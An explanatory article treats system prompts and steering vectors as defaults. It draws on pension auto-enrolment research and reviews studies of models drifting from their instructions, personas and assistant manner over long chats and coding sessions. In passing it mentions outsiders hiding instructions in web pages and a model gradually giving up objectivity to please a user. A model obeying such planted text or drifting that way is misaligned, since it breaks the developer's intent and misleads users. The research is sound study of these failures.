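# System prompts and steering vectors as defaults, and when those defaults fail to hold

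## Defaults, hard constraints, system prompts and steering vectors

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that the model uses to compute those probabilities. Retraining is slow and expensive, so a developer who wants different behaviour in one product often leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs. One way is to put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Another, which requires access to the model's internals, is to add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its calculations.

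System prompts and steering vectors both change what a model does when nobody asks for anything else. Their effect is less obvious once someone does ask, or once a conversation has run for an hour. Psychologists and economists have studied a similar problem in people for decades. They use the word "default" for an option that applies unless a person chooses otherwise, such as a pre-ticked box on a form, and they know a fair amount about when people keep defaults and when they change them.

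### Defaults and hard constraints

A default is what happens unless someone or something overrides it. A hard constraint is a limit meant to hold whatever anyone says or does.

Many microwave ovens have both a default and a hard constraint. Pressing the start button runs the oven for thirty seconds at full power by default, but a cook can enter another setting, such as two minutes at half power. The door switch is a hard constraint because it prevents the oven from heating while the door is open, no matter which buttons the cook presses.

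The difference between a default and a hard constraint shows only when someone tries to override it, not in how often the behaviour occurs. In a household where nobody ever touches the timer, the oven runs for thirty seconds every time, and a year's log of its use would make the default look as firm as the door switch. What the designer intended can also differ from what the device does. If a worn latch lets the oven run with the door ajar, the manufacturer still intended a hard constraint, but the constraint failed.

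### How a system prompt acts

A system prompt is text that a chat application combines with the conversation so far and markers showing who wrote each message. The model processes this whole sequence, called its context, each time it replies. Any token in the context can shift the probabilities of the next one, so the developer's prompt affects the reply through the same computation as the user's messages, with no separate mechanism.

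Models are trained to give system prompts priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The role determines which instruction should take precedence in a conflict, and OpenAI trains its models towards that ranking. OpenAI calls its own messages "system messages" and those from the company that built the application "developer messages", but people commonly call both the system prompt.

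The model's own earlier replies and the outputs of tools such as web search carry no authority in this scheme. They still influence what the model writes next because they are in its context, so the effect of ten thousand tokens of accumulated chat can differ from what the scheme prescribes.

System prompts set many ordinary defaults. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a "personality system prompt update" of January 22, 2026, which made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, though users could still select a different style in their settings. A prompt can also include the condition for departing from a default. *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* (Frazier, 2026) quotes a line from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, under which Claude should leave out bullet points, headers and bold type whenever the person explicitly asks for that.

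### How a steering vector acts

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes the list up to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the developer adds to the activations at a chosen layer. If h stands for the activations, d for the direction and m for the steering strength, then during the run

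h becomes h + m·d.

A larger m pushes harder, and a negative m pushes the opposite way.

Researchers often obtain d by contrastive activation addition (CAA). Nina Rimsky and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023 on Meta's Llama 2 models, wrote pairs of texts that differed only in the behaviour of interest: the same multiple-choice question, followed once by an answer that showed the behaviour and once by an answer that did not. They ran the model on every text, recorded the activations at the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

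d = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it).

The averaging matters because any single pair of texts differs in incidental ways as well, and those differences tend to cancel over many pairs.

As a toy example, suppose a layer has only two activations and the behaviour is a formal tone. Two formal texts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 2). Two informal texts give (1, 1) and (1, 5), which average to (1, 3). Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives d = (2, −1). Suppose also that the later layers subtract the second activation from the first, and that the reply is formal when the result is above zero.

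An ordinary question from a user produces h = (1, 4). The result is −3, so the unsteered reply is informal. At strength m = 1, the activations become (3, 3) and the result is 0, which is the boundary between informal and formal. At m = 2, they become (5, 2), the result is 3, and the reply is formal.

Now suppose the user asks for slang. The request changes the text, which changes the activations, so h is now (−3, 5) and the result is −8. Adding the same vector at m = 2 gives (1, 3), with a result of −2, so the reply stays informal. Raising the strength to 3 would give (3, 2) and restore the formal tone, but it would also move the ordinary question to (7, 1), outside the range of all four example texts. In real models too, large strengths can damage the quality of the text.

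The example is crude, since real layers have thousands of activations and do more than subtract, but it shows why a steering vector is not close to a hard constraint. A user cannot delete the vector by typing, because it is not in the conversation, but the user's words still contribute to the same sum. The developer can therefore guarantee that the vector is added, but not that the model will behave as intended. A plain steering vector also has no equivalent of the clause about formatting in Claude's prompt, so it is added at the same strength even when the user has a good reason to want something else.

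### OpenAI's hard rules and two sorts of default

A steering vector has no rank because it is not an instruction. OpenAI has a fairly elaborate ranking for instructions. Its post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) separates hard rules from defaults, then divides the defaults by what it takes to change them.

| Kind of rule | What may displace it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing that a developer or user writes | No help with making a bomb |
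| User-level default | An explicit instruction only | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline-level default | An explicit instruction or a cue in the context | Tone and style |

The Model Spec illustrates the guideline level with a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request implies swearing without mentioning it, and that is enough to override the guideline against swearing. OpenAI wants the objectivity default to change only when a user explicitly asks for a different factual stance, so that the change is visible to everyone concerned.

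The table is based on five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no message can change them. If two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing. System-level rules bind developers and users, but OpenAI can vary them through its own system messages, for instance according to a user's age. Whether a constraint is hard therefore depends on a person's position, since OpenAI can adjust system-level rules that users cannot.

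The same holds one level down, between developer and user. To find out which instructions apply, the model should gather all the candidates, then discard any that conflict with a higher level or that a later message at the same level has replaced. For example, if a developer tells a homework tutor never to give the final answer, the tutor should still withhold it when a pupil types "just tell me the answer", because the developer's instruction outranks the pupil's. A general chatbot with no such prompt should give the answer. A developer's system prompt can therefore replace OpenAI's own defaults, but by design the user can't override it. Whether models treat it that way is an empirical question.

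Even if a capable model could work out sensible behaviour from general aims, written defaults are useful because more than one behaviour may be reasonable. OpenAI gives the example of a request for code that does not specify whether the person wants an explanation or just something that runs. A written default makes the outcome predictable, and developers who dislike it know what to change.

OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. It made a set of smaller changes in August 2026, then reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. It presented this version on October 29 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version still distinguishes between rules and defaults. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults which users and developers can change,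 with firm limits only where people need protection, and that most of the style rules are gone. After comparing the old and new texts in detail, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the chain of command is fundamentally the same, with user-level principles still requiring an explicit override and guidelines still yielding to context.

One hard rule did become a default. The instruction to control and communicate side effects, such as deleting a file while finishing some other task, moved from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Even so, the change shows that a company can edit its list of hard constraints.

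### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's counterpart is a long document called a constitution. Anthropic said when it published the current approach in January 2026 that it prefers to give Claude reasons and rely on judgement, because rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. It makes an exception for a few high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. With these "hard constraints", Anthropic accepts some rigidity in return for behaviour that is easier to predict and test.

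*Evaluating the New Constitution* (Shany, 2026) distinguishes the listed hard constraints from the considerations that Claude should weigh when deciding whether to do something. *Claude's New Constitution*, by the think tank BISI, describes a further category of defaults that operators and users can adjust within set boundaries, and contrasts these with absolute prohibitions. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, and they usually adjust defaults through the system prompt. As Frazier reads the constitution, Claude should respect an operator's restrictions even when a user insists on another kind of answer, although Anthropic can still protect users from operators who try to violate the core values.

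The order of precedence thus resembles OpenAI's. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) summarises it as Anthropic over operators over users. Abiri also notes that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The company has said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text. Even a hard constraint, which no one can argue away in conversation, may therefore not apply to every model that Anthropic sells.

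A clause in the constitution works through a different mechanism from a line in a system prompt. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and helped write the constitution, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that such a document can serve as instructions to a model, much as a system prompt does, but that its more important use is in making and grading training data. On this account, the hard constraints end up in the weights, and an operator cannot remove them by leaving a sentence out of a prompt. Training still produces a tendency, possibly a very strong one, rather than a physical block like the switch on the microwave door, which cuts the current. It takes experiments to find out how strong the tendency is.

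Both companies acknowledge that their models may not behave as their documents describe. OpenAI writes that the Model Spec is partly a target and usually runs up to three months ahead of what its models do. It explains that training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce the wrong behavior elsewhere. Constantin notes that OpenAI again admitted with the October version that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Anthropic likewise asks readers to remember the "gap between intention and reality". The documents are therefore useful for identifying failures, but they are not evidence that a given rule holds. Under the Model Spec, for example, it is a failure if a model gradually gives up its objectivity to please a user, but not if it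 swears when playing a pirate, which is what OpenAI wanted.

### Why people stay with defaults

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why people stick with defaults. The simplest is that switching takes effort, such as a form, a phone call, or at least some thought, and many people never get round to it. Another is endorsement, where people take the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it, such as an employer or a public authority, had a reason. The last is attachment to the status quo. People see the default as something they already have, so switching feels like giving it up, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains.

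A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of outcomes within them. For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion turns a d of 0.68 into an increase of about 1.23 in the log odds. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of something and the probability of its opposite. If half of people would pick an option when it was not preselected, about 77% would pick it when it was.

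The results behind that average varied widely. Most of the studies found a positive effect, several found nothing significant, and in two the default put people off the option it was supposed to promote. Defaults did better in consumer choices and worse in environmental ones. They also did better where they worked through endorsement or a sense of the status quo. The analysis did not identify effort as a factor, but it may still matter, since opting out takes a single click in many experiments, which leaves little effort to vary. The studies also differ in many other respects, so comparing them gives only suggestive evidence of why some defaults work better than others.

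A dispute in 2022 cast doubt on the averages. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues had combined more than 200 studies of nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. They found an average effect of d = 0.43, with defaults among the stronger interventions, but acknowledged signs of publication bias. Studies that find an effect are published more easily than studies that find none, which makes the published average too high. In their reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with statistical models of this bias. Their corrected average was d = 0.04, with an interval from zero to 0.14.

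The 0.04 is an average over reminders, information labels, defaults and many other interventions, so it does not show that defaults do nothing. Maier and colleagues judged the evidence undecided for interventions that alter the structure of the choice, the group that includes defaults. They also stressed that the effects varied so much that some nudges could well work even if the average one did not. This suggests that 0.68 is probably too high as an estimate for defaults in general, and that nobody can tell from a general figure whether a particular default will hold. Finding that out requires looking at particular cases, preferably ones where the records cover everybody affected and do not depend on which results were published.

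### Two ways out of a model's default

A human default normally has one chooser, such as an employee or a customer. The default continues unless that person opts out, meaning that they actively choose to leave.

A language model's behaviour can depart from a default in two ways. The user can ask for something else, which is an override and the closer of the two to opting out. The behaviour can also drift, moving away from the default gradually over the conversation without any request. Drift has no close counterpart in the ticked box, which stays ticked until someone changes it.

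Effort, endorsement and attachment to the status quo, the three human reasons for keeping a default, may help explain why a user never asks a chatbot for a different style. OpenAI also points out that users may be unaware of any developer or system messages, so they may not know there is anything to change. None of this explains why the model itself follows or departs from an instruction. That depends on what is in the context, what training has taught the model to do with it, and what any steering vector adds.

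Drift can also be hard to tell from a legitimate change. OpenAI's guideline-level defaults are supposed to change with context without an explicit request, so a model that becomes steadily more casual with a casual user may be working as intended. The same model is not working as intended if it becomes steadily less truthful. The two changes look much alike in a transcript, and a reader can tell them apart only by knowing what the developer intended for each behaviour.

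### Five questions for any default

The same five questions can be put to a pension plan, a system prompt or a steering vector.

1. Does it hold when nothing pushes? A default that fails here was never established. In the toy example, the vector at strength 1 only brought the model to the edge of a formal tone, with no one asking for anything different.

2. Does it yield to an explicit choice? A default ought to, at least when the person choosing has the standing to do so. A hard constraint ought not to. The same test result can therefore be a success for one and a failure for the other.

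3. Does it fade? People may leave an option slowly over the years, and a model may drift over the turns of a conversation. A test that consists of a single question and a single answer cannot detect either.

4. Can an interested party dislodge it? The person pushing may be someone who profits from the departure, such as a company that wants its customers out of a protective default, or an outsider who hides instructions in a web page for a model to find. Under the Model Spec, text of that kind has no authority unless a proper instruction gives it some. A default can be perfectly easy to leave for the person it serves and still be too weak against someone else's sales effort.

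5. Does it backfire? An intervention backfires when it produces the opposite of its aim, as two of the 58 studies found, or when it carries a cost elsewhere that offsets the benefit. The second kind is easy to miss, because a researcher who measures only the target behaviour will record a success.

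## Automatic enrolment in pension plans

The best-known example of a default that people tend to keep comes from American workplace pensions. A 401(k) plan is a retirement account that an employer runs for its staff. Employees pay in a share of their wages, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. In a traditional plan, new employees save nothing until they sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a default rate, usually between 3% and 6% of pay, and they can change the rate or opt out.

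### How the case became famous

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new staff automatically. Participation among employees with 3 to 15 months of service rose from 37% to 86%, according to a history of this research by some of the people who did it (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*). Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. Few employees who joined before the change had chosen that combination, so the default did not simply match what people already wanted. Madrian and Shea attributed the result to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice.

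Defaults also affected how much people saved. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that raised its default contribution from 3% to 6% of pay. The lowest rate that earned the full employer match was 6%. After 15 to 24 months under the 3% default, 28% of employees were contributing 3% of pay and 24% were contributing 6%. Under the 6% default, 4% were contributing 3% of pay and 49% were contributing 6%.

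Employees do leave when the default is far from what they want. Taha Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* examines 101 plans that raised an existing default contribution rate. Where the increase was four percentage points, participation fell by about three points, and more people chose a rate below the old default.

The next step was automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate every year, typically by one percentage point, unless the employee opts out. In 2013 Shlomo Benartzi, Ehud Peleg and Richard Thaler reported that about 25% of employees took up escalation when they had to ask for it and about 85% when it was the default. But the 85% mostly counted people who had not opted out yet, because in all but one of the plans the data ended before the first increase was due. In the one plan that had reached its first increase, only 9%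 had opted out, so the high figure looked plausible.

Lawmakers acted on this research. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged American employers to adopt both policies, and the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to include them.

### Following everyone who joined

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had produced the early evidence, returned to the question with longer records in *Smaller than We Thought*. From 86 introductions of automatic policies at American firms, they kept the nine that applied only to new employees, had usable data and were not followed by another automatic policy during the study period. Four firms had introduced automatic enrolment alone, two had added escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three had introduced both together. The researchers compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after a policy began with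 55,937 who joined the same firms in the year before.

Account balances would have been a poor basis for comparison, because the two groups invested at different times and often in different funds. Choi and colleagues instead calculated a hypothetical balance for each employee, month by month:

b_t = 1.05^(1/12) · b_(t−1) + c_t · (1 + m·v) / 12

Here b is the balance as a fraction of annual salary, c_t is the employee's contribution rate in month t, and m is the employer's match per dollar. The last term, v, is the vested share of the match, which the employee is entitled to keep after leaving. The calculation assumes that every account earns 5% a year, regardless of actual market returns.

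When an employee leaves, the calculation deducts the cash that people with a similar balance typically withdraw. The final step is to find the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same balance, b_T, over T months with no employer money and no withdrawals:

c* = 12 · b_T · (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Choi and colleagues call c* the equivalent constant contribution rate. Suppose a worker on $30,000 a year contributes 3% of pay, the employer matches it in full, and the worker leaves after twelve months with none of the match vested. Contributions nominally total 6% of pay, but the worker leaves with about $920. Automatically enrolled employees who left with less than $1,000 took out an average of 95% of the money as cash, so the worker's equivalent constant rate is only about 0.16%.

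The average includes everyone who joined, even people who left within weeks. It represents a long-run saving rate, assuming people move to another employer with the same kind of plan and behave the same way there.

### From 2.6 points to 0.6

The table below shows how the estimated gain from automatic policies shrinks as the calculation becomes more complete. The figures are percentage points of income, adjusted for age, sex, pay and length of service.

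| What the estimate takes into account | Enrolment only (4 firms) | Escalation added (2 firms) | Both together (3 firms) | All nine firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of behaviour, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 | 2.5 |
| First year of behaviour, with actual acceptance | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 | 2.2 |
| Five years of behaviour | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 | 1.8 |
| Employer money lost on leaving | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
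| Cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The last column weights each firm equally. Choi and colleagues report that it starts at 2.6, although their estimates for the individual firms average closer to 2.5. With either figure, about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappears.

The first reduction comes from replacing the assumed 85% acceptance of escalation with the observed rates. In a wider sample of 21 firms, an average of 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. These figures slightly understate acceptance because they count employees who had already reached the plan's maximum for escalation as not accepting. Among employees below the maximum, acceptance was 54%, 48% and 39%. First-date acceptance ranged from 14% to 87% across firms.

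Using five years of contributions instead of one lowers the estimate again, because employees who had not been automatically enrolled caught up. At two of the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, these employees raised their contributions faster than the automatically enrolled did, and the gap closed. At a third firm, most of the gap had gone by the end of the first year. Employees in both groups were less passive than the early research suggested. About half of those still at these four firms after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

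Job changes account for the next reduction. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years. At four of the nine firms, employees had to work for more than three years before they could keep any of the employer's match. As a result, many people lost money that had already appeared in their accounts.

Cash withdrawals reduce the gain the most, from 1.4 points to 0.6. On average, employees withdrew 42% of their balances when they left their employer. If everyone had withdrawn that proportion, the gain would have fallen by 42%. It fell by more than half because automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, which people are much more likely to cash out than large ones. The average withdrawal rate was therefore 8.5 percentage points higher in the groups with automatic policies, even though people with similar balances behaved much the same with or without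 those policies.

Some of these withdrawals came from a second default. During the study period, if a departing worker's account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it and send the worker a cheque, unless the worker asked to move the money to another retirement account. A worker who did nothing could therefore be enrolled in the plan and then have the savings paid out after leaving the job.

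### Leaving a default and being caught up

The effect in these figures fades for two different reasons. Suppose that after six months, 90% of employees are saving in a firm with automatic enrolment and 30% in a firm without it. Three years later, the gap has halved from 60 percentage points to 30. The first firm may have fallen to 60% while the other stayed at 30%, in which case a third of the savers have left the default. Or the first firm may still be at 90% while the other has risen to 60%. In that case nobody has left, and the default has mainly led many people to start saving earlier than they otherwise would have.

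The participation figures look more like employees without automatic enrolment catching up over time. Beshears and colleagues report that automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points at six months of service but by only 31 to 34 points at 36 months. At one company they studied, the share of employees who had ever joined a traditional plan rose from about a quarter in the first month to 80% by month 20. Under automatic enrolment, it was about 95% in the second month. These shares include everyone who ever joined, though, so they wouldn't show whether people later left.

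Automatic escalation shows both sources. Acceptance of the increases fell with each date, which is a real departure from the default. But contributions in the comparison group rose at nearly the same pace without escalation, and Choi and colleagues conclude that most employees who accepted the increases would have made similar ones themselves. Escalation would add little to these employees' savings even if they accepted every increase.

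Catching up is also uneven. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds that in more than 100 American plans, the gains from automatic enrolment seen at 12 months are modest on average after 36 months, although savings are still considerably less unequal. An earlier draft based on 34 firms (Choukhmane, 2019) found that the median employee in a traditional plan had caught up in total contributions within three years, but a gap remained at the 25th percentile. The lasting effect is thus concentrated among people who would otherwise have saved very little, so the average understates it for them.

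People do not seem to keep the habit when they change jobs either. Britain introduced automatic enrolment at large employers first, so some workers moved from a firm that had it to one that did not. According to Choukhmane's appendix, these workers were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan than colleagues who had never been enrolled automatically. There was no such difference when the new firm also enrolled people automatically. Choukhmane's explanation is that people who had already saved more felt less need to continue. Some may also have expected their new employer to enrol them soon, and the data are too noisy to separate the two explanations.

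### Costs elsewhere

Automatic enrolment can also lower some people's savings. Four of the nine firms introduced automatic enrolment alone, and the one with the highest default contribution rate, 5%, showed the smallest gain before adjustment. More of its employees took part, but average contributions hardly rose after the first year. Choi and colleagues infer that some people who would otherwise have chosen a higher rate stayed at 5%.

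Borrowing can also offset part of the gain. Beshears and colleagues studied small British employers, whose start dates for automatic enrolment were randomly assigned. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so the debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. But credit scores rose slightly and loan defaults fell, so it is hard to call the policy harmful overall. Withdrawing a pension early can also be reasonable, since someone between jobs may badly need the money.

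### How far to trust the smaller estimate

The main evidence against such a low estimate comes from Vanguard, a large investment company that administers many 401(k) plans. In its plans, 63% of employees accepted escalation after one year, 63% after two and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. Administrators also differ in what they do when an employee changes their contribution rate. Vanguard asks whether the employee wants escalation, with their previous answer already selected. Two other administrators, Voya and Empower, stop escalation, so an employee can leave that default just by choosing a new contribution rate.

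Choi and colleagues repeated their calculation with Vanguard's acceptance rates by randomly assigning more employees to accept. They generously assumed that none of these employees would otherwise have raised their contributions. The gain from adding escalation rose from 0.23 to 0.87 percentage points, and the gain from introducing both policies together from 0.81 to 1.11. The estimate for escalation alone is therefore very sensitive to the acceptance rate, and it comes from only two firms. Even so, the revised figures are less than half the corresponding estimates in the table's first row.

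The average covers only nine firms and weights them equally, so a different set of firms could easily give a different result. One firm supplied 251 of the employees who joined under an automatic policy, but it counts as much as another that supplied 31,565, about half the total. The reasons for the decline are less doubtful because they also appear in much larger samples. Among more than two million participants, Alight, the company that supplied the records, found that 40% of departing workers cashed out their whole account. At Vanguard, 30% of departures happened before the employer's match had fully vested.

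At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the remaining effect of 0.6 percentage points was still 19% of what the comparison group saved. Choi and colleagues think automatic policies are probably still good value.

### Measuring a default over time

Most earlier studies compared employees who were still at the firm on a given date. This can show what a default does to people who remain under it, but in Vanguard's automatic plans 29% of new employees had left within a year and 52% within three. Those who leave may lose their match, withdraw their savings or start again at the bottom of the next employer's escalation schedule. Excluding them overstates the default's lasting effect, and so does measuring early, before the comparison group has had time to catch up.

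A test of a system prompt over a long conversation needs a comparison group too. The researcher should run the same conversation without the prompt, since the model might have ended up behaving that way anyway.

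## System prompts in long conversations

The effect of a system prompt that makes a chatbot reply in French is easier to judge than the effect of a pension default. Without the prompt, the model would answer an English speaker in English, so if it stops replying in French after an hour, the prompt has stopped working. Several research groups have tested whether prompts lose their effect this way even when the user never argues against them.

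### The first measurements

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. One played the user and the other was the agent under test, each with its own system prompt. The agent's prompt might be "Always reply in French", while the simulated user's might be an instruction to be joyful.

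To check the agent at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the conversation, replaced the user's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The test question never entered the conversation, so it could not affect later rounds. Some questions could encourage a lapse, such as asking a joyful chatbot about its most disappointing experience, but the question stayed the same in every round, so it cannot explain a decline.

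The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, text formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In each of 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B and a simulated user had randomly paired prompts. The model followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the simulated user's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably because it was imitating the simulated user's replies. Li and colleagues tried removing the simulated user's prompt and concluded that it did not account for the drift.

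### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected a part of the model called attention. When a model computes the next token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and they determine how much each token contributes to what the head passes on. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

π(t) = a_1 + a_2 + … + a_s

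Here t is the number of tokens so far, s is the number in the system prompt, and a_1 to a_s are the weights on those s tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, π(t) would equal s/t. A 100-token prompt would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000, falling slightly with every token in between.

Li and colleagues saw a different pattern when they plotted one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply, then fell sharply once the other speaker's next message was added. They offer a geometric explanation for a simplified model, in which the tokens the model generates stay within a narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while the user's text brings in new ones. The explanation assumes that the user's tokens are random, which isn't true of real messages.

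The model thus attends to the prompt less and follows it less over the same conversations, but this is only a correlation. The partner's text, the model's earlier replies and the range of topics all grow at the same time, and any of them could weaken the prompt's effect. Li and colleagues describe the finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two declines.

Split-softmax, a proposed remedy, changes attention directly. It replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. In 20 pairings of five system prompts, this made the agent follow its prompt more closely but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also lowered the MMLU score. For a given drop in that score, split-softmax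 kept the agent following its prompt at least as well as repetition did overall, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

This experiment shows that extra attention can strengthen a prompt, but not that the prompt had weakened because it lost attention. Extra attention could help even if the prompt had weakened for another reason.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) supports Li and colleagues' account of the cause more directly, because it reports a causal experiment. It also derives the s/t decline for evenly spread attention. But it cautions that attention weights don't reliably show how information flows, because some tokens attract a lot of weight while carrying nothing specific to the prompt. On this account, the prompt's influence depends on whether a trace of it survives in the model's activations. A smooth s/t decline also doesn't explain the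 flat stretches and sudden drops in the Llama data.

### Personas and rules in newer models

Models have improved greatly since Llama 2 came out in 2023, but assigned personas still fade. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the persona of a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend and did not argue against the persona. After every four turns, four AI judges rated the latest stretch of conversation for 18 symptoms, with a maximum score of 54.

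In the 200 conversations without a reminder, the average score fell by nearly three-quarters, from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. Some of that drop may have come from the change of subject, since a real student might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on from lessons and homework. The experiment had no real students for comparison.

Explicit rules last much better. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models in conversations that set one lasting rule and continued with related requests that did not mention it. They then checked whether the model still applied the rule. The rules included word counts, formats, personas, facts to use and conditional instructions. A reply passed only if it followed the rule and answered the current request.

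The average pass rate hardly changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. It varied much more between models, from 62.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini's pass rate was already 64% at turn 3, so most of its failures did not come from a gradual decline. The smaller differences are not very reliable, because the results for GPT-5.4-mini are inconsistent between two of the tables. Its overall score is 98.4% in one, but its average across the kinds of rule is about 89% in the other.

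In one conversation, GPT-5.4 was told at turn 9 never to recommend a product costing more than $50. At turn 17, it recommended a pair of Sony headphones and gave their price as $349. The rule was a standing instruction but not a system prompt in the usual sense, because it was introduced partway through the conversation.

Zhu and Yuan also checked whether models had lost the rule or merely failed to apply it. For each failed reply, they copied the conversation and asked the model to list its current instructions. In 70 of 79 cases, it could state the rule it had just broken. Gemini accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, but the other models could state the rule at a similar rate, in 27 of 32 cases.

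In a further test of six models, excluding Gemini, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 95.8% at turn 30, then fell to 90.3% at turn 50. For rules involving numbers, the models recalled the rule every time at turn 50 but followed it only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved rules that required the model to count something in its own reply. Counting is difficult for language models at any point in a conversation, so these failures may have more to do with the task than with how long ago the instruction was given.

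### Long coding sessions

Coding agent sessions can run for thousands of steps, far longer than these chats. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) uses records of real coding sessions to test whether models keep the manner of a helpful assistant. This manner comes from training rather than a system prompt, so the study bears on prompts only indirectly, but it usefully separates the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length.

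The main test used one coding session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Ding and colleagues copied the session at 12 points and asked each copy questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A model normally tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after the coding session it might simply choose Python. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

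Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. They included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba, Cohere, NVIDIA and Moonshot. The other six were GPT-5, Mistral Small, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.1, Command R7B and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. A model's developer did not predict the result, and neither did whether it was built for step-by-step reasoning.

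| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The last two rows have almost the same gap, but for different reasons. Llama kept its assistant manner in both conditions, while Opus 4.1 scored low even after filler, so its score had little room to fall.

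Tests on newer models in September 2026 gave equally mixed results. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions in the collection, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was about 0.17 with the main judge but −0.12 with another. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. Ding and colleagues also took measurements without a judge by asking models for a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting. The four Anthropic models in the main test typically wrote answers two to eight times as long after the real session as after filler, and broke the format more often. Newer models usually passed such format tests.

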